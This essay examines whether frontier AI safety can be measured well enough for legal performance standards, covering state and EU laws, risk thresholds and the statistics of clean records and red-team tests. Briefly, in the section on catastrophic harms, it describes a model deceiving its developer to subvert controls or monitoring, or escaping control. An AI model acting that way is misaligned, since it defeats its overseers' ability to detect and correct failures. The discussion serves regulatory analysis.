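# Can AI Safety Be Measured Well Enough for Performance Standards?

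## What a performance standard is and what it must be able to measure

A performance standard is a legal rule that requires a stated result and lets the regulated firm choose how to achieve it. Governments use such rules for factory emissions, fire safety in buildings and the crashworthiness of train cars. Whether a regulator could write one for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, is an open question. The rule would have to cover, above all, catastrophic misuse, in which someone uses a model to kill many people or do enormous damage, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A performance standard works only if someone can check whether the firm has achieved the result, which is hard for these two harms.

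The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, an essay by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, treats a limit on emissions as the classic example of a performance standard, which requires firms to keep their pollution below a set level but lets them choose how. Suppose a power station emits too much sulfur dioxide. A regulator could set a design standard, which prescribes a technique, by ordering the owner to fit a particular scrubber, a device that washes the gas out of the smoke. It could set a performance standard by capping the station's emissions at, say, 100 kilograms an hour. Or it could use management-based regulation and order the owner to study the plant's pollution risks, write a plan to control them and follow the plan. An inspector checks the design standard by looking for the scrubber and the performance standard by reading a monitor in the chimney. To check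 the management rule, the inspector has to read the plan and judge whether the firm carries it out.

Performance standards have long been popular with policymakers. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) describes a workshop where US regulators and academics saw two main advantages in them: firms can look for the cheapest way to comply, and the rule can stay the same when technology changes. The second matters a good deal for AI, where a prescribed technique could soon be out of date. But the participants also agreed that few empirical studies had compared performance standards with the alternatives, and a later essay by Coglianese still described the superiority of performance standards as largely theoretical.

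### Four types of rule

The label "performance-based" is confusing because people apply it to quite different rules. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on high-hazard industries such as offshore oil and pipelines, replaces the usual labels with four types based on two distinctions. A rule can require a means (an action) or an end (a result), and it can apply at the micro level, to one cause or pathway, or at the macro level, to the whole problem.

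| Type | What the rule fixes | Example from the National Academies | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | An action against one cause | Install a particular type of valve | Encrypt the stored model files |
| Micro-ends | A result on one pathway to harm | Limit sulfur dioxide emissions | Refuse a fixed share of test requests for help with weapons |
| Macro-means | How the firm manages the whole problem | Run a safety management program | Write and follow a plan for catastrophic risk |
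| Macro-ends | The final result | Keep the workplace free from recognized hazards | Pay damages if a model causes a catastrophe |

Both types of ends rule are performance standards. Macro-means rules are management-based regulation, although regulators in some industries also call them "performance-based". These rules give firms a lot of freedom, but a firm can fully comply with one and still have an accident.

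A macro-ends rule for AI could simply penalize catastrophes, but the National Academies chapter gives several reasons why that may not be enough. Firms may believe that an accident will never happen to them, and bankruptcy limits what they would pay if it did. When the harm could be catastrophic, a penalty after the event may also be unacceptable as the only control. A regulator who wants to act before the harm occurs therefore needs to measure some earlier result on the path to it.

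### The main AI laws

Five texts dominate the legal discussion.

- The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, notes that the European Commission gained full powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026.
- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the AI Governance Handbook's *EU AI Act* dates to 10 July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply.
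- California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026 according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, imposes nearly the same duties.
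- Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, follows the same pattern and adds yearly independent audits, which start in 2028.

In the National Academies' terms, the core of the three state laws is macro-means. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses "thresholds" for dangerous capabilities and how it applies safeguards in response. The developer picks the thresholds, and the statute doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. The Illinois audit is similar. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the duties on frameworks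 and reports. To turn any of these laws into a performance standard, legislators would have to replace the developer's own threshold with a public one, and they would need a measurement good enough to show whether a model meets it.

### Why catastrophic harms resist measurement

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A regulator trying to measure this outcome directly would face three obstacles.

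Catastrophes are rare enough that even a careless developer could go for years without one, so a clean record hardly distinguishes it from a careful developer. Coglianese and colleagues report that workshop participants thought regulators could measure smokestack emissions but could only predict performance against rare disasters. These predictions are uncertain because nobody can simulate every scenario, and modelers have to make assumptions about how people will behave, for example when they hear a fire alarm. One participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm sincerely reads its own model as proof that its approach is safe. Others replied that prescriptive rules hide the same uncertainty, since often nobody knows how much safety a required technique provides. That reply seems right, though the rarity of catastrophes still makes a performance standard harder to write.

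The harm may also come late. The workshop participants observed that a firm's decisions can take years to affect its safety record, especially when the feared event is unlikely. AI misuse adds a further delay, because a person who gets help from a model may need months or years to act on it. By then the developer may have withdrawn that model and released several more.

The last obstacle is that blaming the model for a harm requires knowing what would have happened without it. SB 53 builds this comparison into its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risks from information that the public could already find, in much the same form, without the help of a foundation model (the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models). The exclusion covers instructions that an attacker could also have found in a library, but not instructions whose only other source was a rival company's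 model. Investigators can observe what an attacker did with the model, but they can only estimate what the same attacker would have done without it. Coglianese and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in ordinary industry, where many things change at once and nobody can isolate the effect of one of them.

Unlike a chimney, a model that escapes its developer's control may interfere with the monitoring meant to detect the failure. The state laws include in their "critical safety incidents" a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, where this materially increases catastrophic risk. Because such deception can hide the incident itself, a low incident count could mean either good control or bad monitoring.

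### Outcomes and proxies

An outcome is the harm itself, or its absence. A proxy is something measurable that a rule uses in place of an outcome it cannot measure. Even the emissions limit relies on a proxy, because it is meant to prevent illness and environmental damage, but the monitor in the chimney measures kilograms of gas. The substitution is reasonable to the extent that researchers know how changes in emissions affect health. Without that knowledge, a proxy can mislead badly.

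From the 1970s, doctors in Europe and the United States worried about patients who survived a heart attack and later died suddenly. Patients whose hearts produced frequent extra beats were more likely to die this way. A portable recorder can count these beats, and certain drugs suppress them. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors prescribed the drugs to suppress the beats without verified evidence that they reduced sudden deaths.

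The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the practice. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that the researchers recruited 2,309 heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs on these patients to see whether the extra beats subsided. Only the 1,727 patients whose beats subsided entered the main comparison, so everyone in it had already passed the proxy test. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to receive a drug or a placebo.

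After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking the drug encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was about 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. That works out to roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

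The extra beats were a warning sign, and the drugs reduced them, but removing the sign did not remove the danger. Measuring more nonlethal outcomes would not have helped much. The abstract of the final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), records no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks or several other nonlethal events. Researchers who had counted only those events would have judged the drugs harmless. The trial's researchers discovered the harm because they counted deaths and had a placebo group for comparison. A regulator of catastrophic AI risk can expect to have neither a count of deaths nor a comparison group.

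*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have applied the trial's result too broadly, to patients with other heart conditions whom the trial never studied. Evidence that any proxy works or fails is likewise limited to the conditions in which someone checked it, so a new population or treatment calls for a new check.

### Six questions to ask of a proxy

Test scores, incident counts and training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) are proxies in this sense. Someone drafting a standard can ask the same six questions about each.

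1. Does it track the harm? When the measure improves, the danger should fall. Extra heartbeats failed here. The further the measured result lies from the harm, the more links in between need evidence: a rule on an aircraft's engine power, to use an example from Coglianese and colleagues, addresses only one of the many causes of crashes.

2. Can it detect the harm at the rate that matters? The arrhythmia trial needed about 1,450 patients to show that deaths had risen from 3.0% to 7.7%. If both rates had been a thousand times lower, the researchers would have needed about 1.5 million patients to observe the same number of deaths. No regulator will have a million frontier models to observe.

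3. Can the result be attributed to one firm? The quality of a river depends on every factory upstream, while the discharge from one pipe belongs to one owner. That is why a limit on discharges is easier to enforce than a target for the river. An attacker who used two companies' models and a search engine presents the river's problem.

4. Does it arrive in time to act? The workshop participants favored indicators well short of the final harm, such as the number of times a year that a nuclear plant shuts down. Early indicators tend to do worse on the first question, however. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* cautions that data on near misses and similar events may not correlate closely enough with major accidents to support enforceable ends-based rules, though regulators can still learn from them.

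5. Would another tester, or a court, get the same answer? A railroad rule can say that trackside vegetation must not become "a fire hazard", or that it must stay at least three feet from the track. Two inspectors could disagree for a long time about the first version. They can settle the second with a tape measure, although three feet may be the wrong distance.

6. Does it survive being a target? Once a firm's permission to sell depends on a number, the firm has a reason to improve the number by any route. Coglianese's essay cites Volkswagen, which evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, and warns too of "tunnel vision", where firms meet a narrow goal at the expense of others. Cheating is not necessary for a proxy to fail in this way. The doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide wanted their patients to live.

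How well a proxy must do on each question depends on what it is used for. Coglianese and colleagues distinguish using performance as a legal command from using it to direct inspections or to decide which firms face stricter rules. The three state laws use training compute for the last purpose, counting a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a mistake means that a low-risk firm has to file paperwork or a risky one doesn't. If a regulator used a number to decide whether a model was safe enough to release, a mistake could clear a dangerous model, so the evidence behind the number would have to be much stronger.

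## Stating the harm to be prevented and how much risk is acceptable

A performance standard for preventing catastrophes has to state how severe an event must be to count and how often the public will tolerate one. The American state laws give figures only for severity, and the EU's AI Act gives none for either. Regulators of nuclear reactors and airliners chose numbers decades ago, but most of their reasons don't apply to AI.

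### How the laws define the harm

The three state laws share a threshold for catastrophe: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The figure of 50 is a political choice. An earlier version of SB 53, analyzed by a California State Assembly committee, set the threshold at more than 100 people. A later Assembly analysis shows that legislators had halved that number by September 2025 but kept the $1 billion threshold. In 2024, a House of Lords committee set a much higher threshold for catastrophic risk, above 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage, according to Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report*.

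The EU definition is broader and has no figures. Article 3 of the AI Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the string of businesses that build on a model. The Code of Practice names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

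The state laws don't treat mass manipulation as a separate category of harm, and the words "single incident" exclude most harms that build up slowly. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would total $2 billion, but none would come near the threshold. If one model ran them all as a single campaign, a court would have to decide whether they counted as one incident.

Other words in SB 53 raise similar problems.

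| Words in SB 53 | What an investigator could count | What calls for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "more than 50 people" | Deaths and hospital admissions | Which injuries are serious, and how long after the event to keep counting |
| "one billion dollars" | Repair bills and insurance claims | The value of intangible property, such as stolen designs |
| "no meaningful human oversight" | Logged human approvals | Whether someone who approves hundreds of actions an hour is overseeing them |
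| "foreseeable" | Warnings in the developer's files | What a careful developer would have expected without a warning |
| "materially contribute" | Saved conversations with the attacker | How much help is enough |

In AGORA's text of the statute, the definitions cover "model weight" and "property" but not "foreseeable", "material" or "serious injury". These omissions matter more before a release, when a regulator has to decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", than after an attack, when investigators can count the dead. "Material" presumably means large enough to matter, but that doesn't settle whether a chance of one in a hundred qualifies, or one in a million. The word "foreseeable" could even give developers a reason to run fewer tests, if they could then say that they foresaw less. Courts usually avoid this problem by asking what a reasonable person in the developer's position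 would have foreseen, which is a judgement about conduct rather than a measurement.

Neither California's SB 53 nor the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act sets an acceptable level of risk that a model could be tested against. The closest either comes is a statement of legislative intent that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

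### How other industries chose their numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals on a trial basis in 1983 and in final form in 1986. For someone living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The average American's yearly risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so the goal came to about 5 in 10 million. A second goal limits cancer deaths from the plant's operation to 0.1% of cancer deaths from all other causes. In the 1983 version, the first goal covered people within one mile of a plant and the second covered everyone within 50 miles. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a survey of such thresholds from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the commission compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor,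 and consulted the public.

The commission uses these goals to judge whether the industry as a whole needs new requirements, not to pass or fail individual plants. It then writes those requirements in terms that are easier to check.

Aviation's figure is stricter, and easier to misread because it applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. In guidance from 1988, the Federal Aviation Administration said that a failure condition that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived that figure from the accident record. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than that. They made the admittedly arbitrary assumption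 that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could each be catastrophic, and gave each one a hundredth of the total. The limit for all these failures combined is therefore one in ten million per flight hour.

British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the general British rule requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics find that rule vague, but it gives an operator a reason to keep improving safety after meeting the 1 in 10,000 limit.

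Koessler and colleagues found that regulators arrive at such figures in three ways. Some look at the risks that people already accept, for example by driving. A few do a cost-benefit analysis, and most seem to copy another industry or country. Copying has produced wide agreement on the risk to one individual, which many regulators limit to 1 in a million a year, but not on the risk of large accidents. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators call acceptable ranges from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

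Someone drafting an AI standard could choose any figure in that range, which spans a factor of 100,000, and cite a respectable precedent. The better arguments for a particular figure are hard to apply to AI. Aviation had an accident record and nuclear power could be compared with coal, but frontier AI has no record of catastrophes and no obvious competitor that supplies the same benefits. Maritime regulators attempted a cost-benefit calculation, using a ratio of benefits to deaths borrowed from aviation and estimating the benefits from company revenues. For AI, this method would leave out much of the benefit, since a scientific discovery may never appear in the developer's accounts.

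### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

All these figures are risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain things. A risk threshold might allow a model to raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by at most a stated amount. A capability threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, whether or not any novice wants to make one.

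Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are better in principle. These thresholds concern the harm itself, so they can't single out a harmless ability by mistake. They also put different dangers in the same units, so a regulator can see whether it is being stricter about cyberattacks than about pathogens. And a developer that commits to a limit in advance can't decide what is acceptable after seeing its estimate.

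The risk is hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rest on models and expert opinion. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. And because many of the assumptions are uncertain, a developer that needs a low estimate can choose the ones that lower it. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a scenario into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and asking different assessors about each, so that nobody can push the overall estimate toward the result they want.

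They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Suppose the limit is one extra mass-casualty attack per 100,000 years, ten groups a year try to acquire a biological weapon, and one in ten of those that acquire one goes on to cause mass casualties. The model may then add at most 1 in 100,000 to each group's chance of acquiring the weapon, and the capability threshold should be set at the level of ability where the model would start to add more than that. If only one group a year is trying, the limit for the same model rises to 1 in 10,000, and the developer probably doesn't know which number of groups is right. With this method, the developer at least has to state the assumption, which isn't necessary when picking a capability threshold by intuition.

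No regulator had used capability thresholds when Koessler and colleagues wrote in June 2024. Legislators have since adopted them, though under SB 53 developers set the level themselves. The Code of Practice goes a little further by requiring its signatories to define measurable tiers of capability for each systemic risk, and they may add estimates of the risk itself. Neither text sets a public limit on the probability of catastrophe.

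AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That pace of change is a good reason not to prescribe techniques. It is a weaker reason not to set a risk threshold, which leaves the choice of technique open and need not change when the technology does. A better reason to wait before setting a threshold is that the risk estimates are weak.

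The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, starting with "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. It also observes that the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, depends on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. A legal power to act would not fully solve that problem, because two assessors can agree on everything a model can do and still disagree on whether it is safe enough. Without a stated limit, they have no standard for settling the disagreement.

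Twelve days later the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four "guardrails" for an international agreement. One is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The announcement gives no likelihood or severity for any of the four, though the Office promises details of new international standards from the institute before the next G20 meeting.

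### A worked risk budget

Suppose a legislature decided that the whole frontier industry may cause at most one catastrophe, in SB 53's sense, every 10,000 years. Suppose also that 20 frontier models are in service, each handling a billion conversations a day. All three figures are illustrative.

- The industry's allowance is 1 in 10,000 a year, or 100 in a million.
- Equal shares give each model 100 ÷ 20 = 5 in a million per year.
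- Each model handles 365 billion conversations a year, so the allowance per conversation is 0.000005 ÷ 365,000,000,000, or about 1.4 in 10^17.

That last figure is one catastrophe in roughly 70 quadrillion conversations. This rate is so low that whether anyone could demonstrate it needs separate treatment. It would also make a poor legal limit, because almost all conversations carry no risk, while a few users may account for most of it and spread their questions over months. A model that escapes from its developer's servers may not be in a conversation at all. The yearly figure per model is more useful.

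If every model got an equal share, a company could double its allowance by selling one model under two names. The regulator could close this loophole by giving allowances to companies instead of models. It could also divide the budget in proportion to use. A model with half of all conversations would then get 50 in a million and a model with 1% would get 1 in a million, which is the same risk per conversation. But danger isn't proportional to use, since attackers may choose a little-used model because its safeguards are weak.

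A further difficulty is that each new model reduces the share of the risk budget available to the others. If the number of models rose from 20 to 40, every share would fall to 2.5 in a million, and a model that had complied could be in breach without having changed. Aviation and nuclear regulators avoid this by fixing a rate per flight hour or per reactor-year and letting the total risk grow with the industry. A legislature that wants to limit the total risk would have to hold part of the budget in reserve or tighten the limits from time to time.

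The budget also has to cover every route to harm. US regulators of rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, they replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. A combined limit lets an operator accept more risk from one hazard if it reduces the risk from another. For AI, separate limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control might be wiser at first, because under a combined limit a developer could offset a well-measured risk with an optimistic guess about a poorly measured one.

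Finally, the drafter has to specify the period and area in which harm counts. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 12-month window would suit the business calendar but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A 50-mile radius makes sense for a nuclear reactor, but a model's users and victims could be anywhere.

### What "caused by the model" can mean

A budget for the harm that models cause needs a clear definition of "cause". Under the traditional legal test, a model causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. On its own, this test is too broad, since it would count an attack that depended on a chatbot's translation of a bus timetable. This is presumably why SB 53 requires a material contribution from the model. The statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the same number of deaths may or may not count depending on who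 used the model.

For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the marginal risk, meaning the increase in risk that the model causes. They would state this increase as an absolute amount, not a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Measuring the increase requires a baseline, and they find no settled answer on whether that baseline should include existing AI systems.

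The choice of baseline can decide whether every model passes or every model fails. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 in 1,000 without AI and 2 in 1,000 once any one of 20 equally capable models is available, with no further increase from the other 19. If each model is compared with a world that already has the other 19, it adds no risk, so all 20 pass, even though together they have added 1 in 1,000, ten times the industry's whole budget. Compared with a world without AI, every model adds 1 in 1,000 and fails, and the 20 increases sum to twenty times the real one. A regulator could instead estimate the joint increase and divide it among the models that could have supplied the help. Each model's share would be 50 in a million, ten times its allowance, and the shares would add up to the true total.

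If the baseline includes competitors' models, each company could also justify a reckless release by pointing to the reckless releases it expects from the others. SB 53 partly prevents this by leaving other foundation models out of the baseline, but only for information that a model gives out. For an attack that the model carries out itself, the statute has no baseline beyond the words "materially contribute".

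Loss of control is simpler in this one respect. Without AI, there is no risk of an AI system escaping, so the increase in risk from AI equals the total risk.

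## Calculating what a record without catastrophes can prove

A developer whose models have run for years without a catastrophe will naturally cite that record as evidence of safety. How much the record proves depends on how long it is and how rare catastrophes are claimed to be. To prove that risk is as low as the levels discussed so far, the record would have to cover thousands of years.

### The rule of three

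Suppose a model has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in each year of service, and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The probability of one clean year is 1 − p, and the probability of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The regulator wants the highest value of p that is still compatible with the record. By convention, this is the value at which a model would have only a 5% chance of staying clean for so long:

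(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

If 20 models each run for two years without a catastrophe, they accumulate 40 model-years, and the upper bound is 3/40, or 7.5% a year (7.2% by the exact equation). Models with a higher risk would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The actual risk may be far lower, so the bound is not an estimate of it. A regulator could demand more or less than 95% confidence, depending on how it weighs false passes against false fails.

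To show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per model-year, the regulator would need 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, or 29,956 by the exact equation. Twenty models would take about 1,500 years to accumulate them. The worked budget in the previous section was stricter, at 5 in a million per model-year. Showing that the risk is below that level would require 600,000 model-years without a catastrophe, or 30,000 years with 20 models.

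Counting conversations instead of years does not shorten the wait. For the same budget, the rule of three requires about 2.2 × 10^17 conversations without a catastrophe, and the 20 models would still need 30,000 years to hold that many.

A short record also does little to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Models that just meet the target of 1 in 10,000 have a 99.6% chance of completing 40 model-years without a catastrophe. Models ten times as dangerous have a 96% chance, and models a hundred times as dangerous still have a 67% chance.

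### What software engineers found

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago with the computers that control aircraft and reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, gives the example of a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

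Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether engineers could fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, the program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and each one that remains takes longer to find. A developer that patches its model after every successful attack should expect the same pattern.

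Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a month in service, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the necessary testing takes 16 days. AI developers have a similar advantage because they can run huge numbers of test conversations in parallel. But someone also has to judge whether each response was harmful, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking an output often takes longer than producing it.

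Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked a slightly different question. If a system has run for t0 hours without failing, what is the chance that it will run for a further t hours? They started from ignorance, treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible. A system with failure rate λ has a probability of e^(−λt0) of surviving the first t0 hours, so after a clean run each rate is weighted by that probability. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over these weights gives a simple answer:

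t0 / (t0 + t)

A system therefore has an even chance of running without a catastrophe for as long again as it already has. After one clean year, it has a 1 in 11 chance of completing ten more. To have an even chance of completing 10,000 more clean years, it must already have completed 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini conceded that their starting assumption was rather unrealistic, since it treats absurdly high failure rates as just as likely as low ones. However, they found that classical statistics usually gives an answer within a factor of ten of theirs.

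Regulators have dealt with this gap in two ways. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours did not cover software faults. The certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote described good development practice instead of setting a numerical requirement for software, because nobody had a trustworthy way to test whether software met one. British nuclear guidance did not let a plant's designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had been built, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate system.

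### Adding prior evidence

One objection to these calculations is that they ignore what engineers already know about how they built the system and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a "prior" probability for each possible failure rate and combines it with the record. A strong enough prior can make up for a short record.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted the principle and calculated how strong the prior would have to be. In their example, the system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failing in tests. One prior that would let an assessor conclude that the system meets this requirement already gives it a 46% chance of surviving that long. The 1,000 hours of testing raise this to 50%, so nearly all of the assessor's confidence comes from the prior.

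A developer might justify its prior by pointing to earlier products made in the same way. If n earlier products all met the target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product will miss the target. Even that is optimistic for frontier models, because we know only that earlier models haven't yet caused a catastrophe, not that they met a target of 1 in 10,000.

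A full Bayesian calculation also needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which is far more detail than most assessors can defend. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the conclusions are very sensitive to these details when there are few or no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method developed for safety-critical software, needs much less detail. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) give the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that a robot cannot fail catastrophically in a given situation, and who has no view on how the other 20% is spread over the possible failure rates. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favorable conclusion.

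The same reasoning works for a frontier model. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. The assessor wants to show that the yearly risk is at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, all the remaining probability, 1 − θ, lies just above that limit, where a clean record does least to rule it out. To reach 95% confidence, the assessor needs about ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) ÷ 0.0001 model-years without a catastrophe.

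| Initial confidence that a catastrophe is impossible | Clean model-years needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with θ at 50% gains almost nothing over the rule of three, while one who starts at 95% can approve the model without any record. Letting the developer set θ would therefore effectively let it decide whether the model is approved.

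The kind of confidence matters as well as the amount. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the risk is at or below 1 in 10,000, but not that it is zero. In the worst case, all of that 90% probability is exactly at the limit and the other 10% is just above it. A clean record can't distinguish two almost identical rates, so the worst-case confidence stays at 90% however long the record gets.

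Strong priors can be reasonable in some fields. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that relatively high initial confidence in a driverless car could reduce the required road testing to a feasible amount. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor could base this confidence on strict compliance with an established industrial safety standard. Frontier AI has no development standard with a comparable history, and "impossible" is a hard claim to defend for a system that will discuss almost any subject with almost anyone. The best support would probably be evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability altogether, but the test that supplied it would also need checking.

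Zhao and colleagues add that when a robot fails catastrophically, its designers normally change it, which makes the old data obsolete. Assessors therefore tend to see only records without catastrophes, and standard methods produce overly optimistic estimates from them. AI developers would presumably also change a model after a catastrophe and start a new record.

### Clean red-team results

Developers can use red-team tests as trials instead of waiting for real attacks. In these tests, people or programs write prompts meant to make a model produce harmful responses, and each prompt can count as one trial. Kaur applies the rule of three to AdvBench, a public set of 520 such prompts. If a model gives no harmful response to any of them, the upper bound on its harm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57%, which is about one prompt in 174.

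How useful that is depends on how common the harm is.

| True rate of harmful responses | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, which is enough for the first row but not the second. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 10,000 would probably pass all eight.

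Kaur does not conclude that such benchmarks are worthless. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed for harms that occur at a rate of 1 in 100, and for these harms a clean result is strong evidence. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. Zero harms in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to produce about five. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower one. A regulator could therefore use tests of a practical size to set a performance standard for common harms, such as abusive replies to ordinary users.

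Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate, testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. A developer that announces such an improvement from a few hundred prompts may be right, but a test that small could easily miss a real difference or show one by luck.

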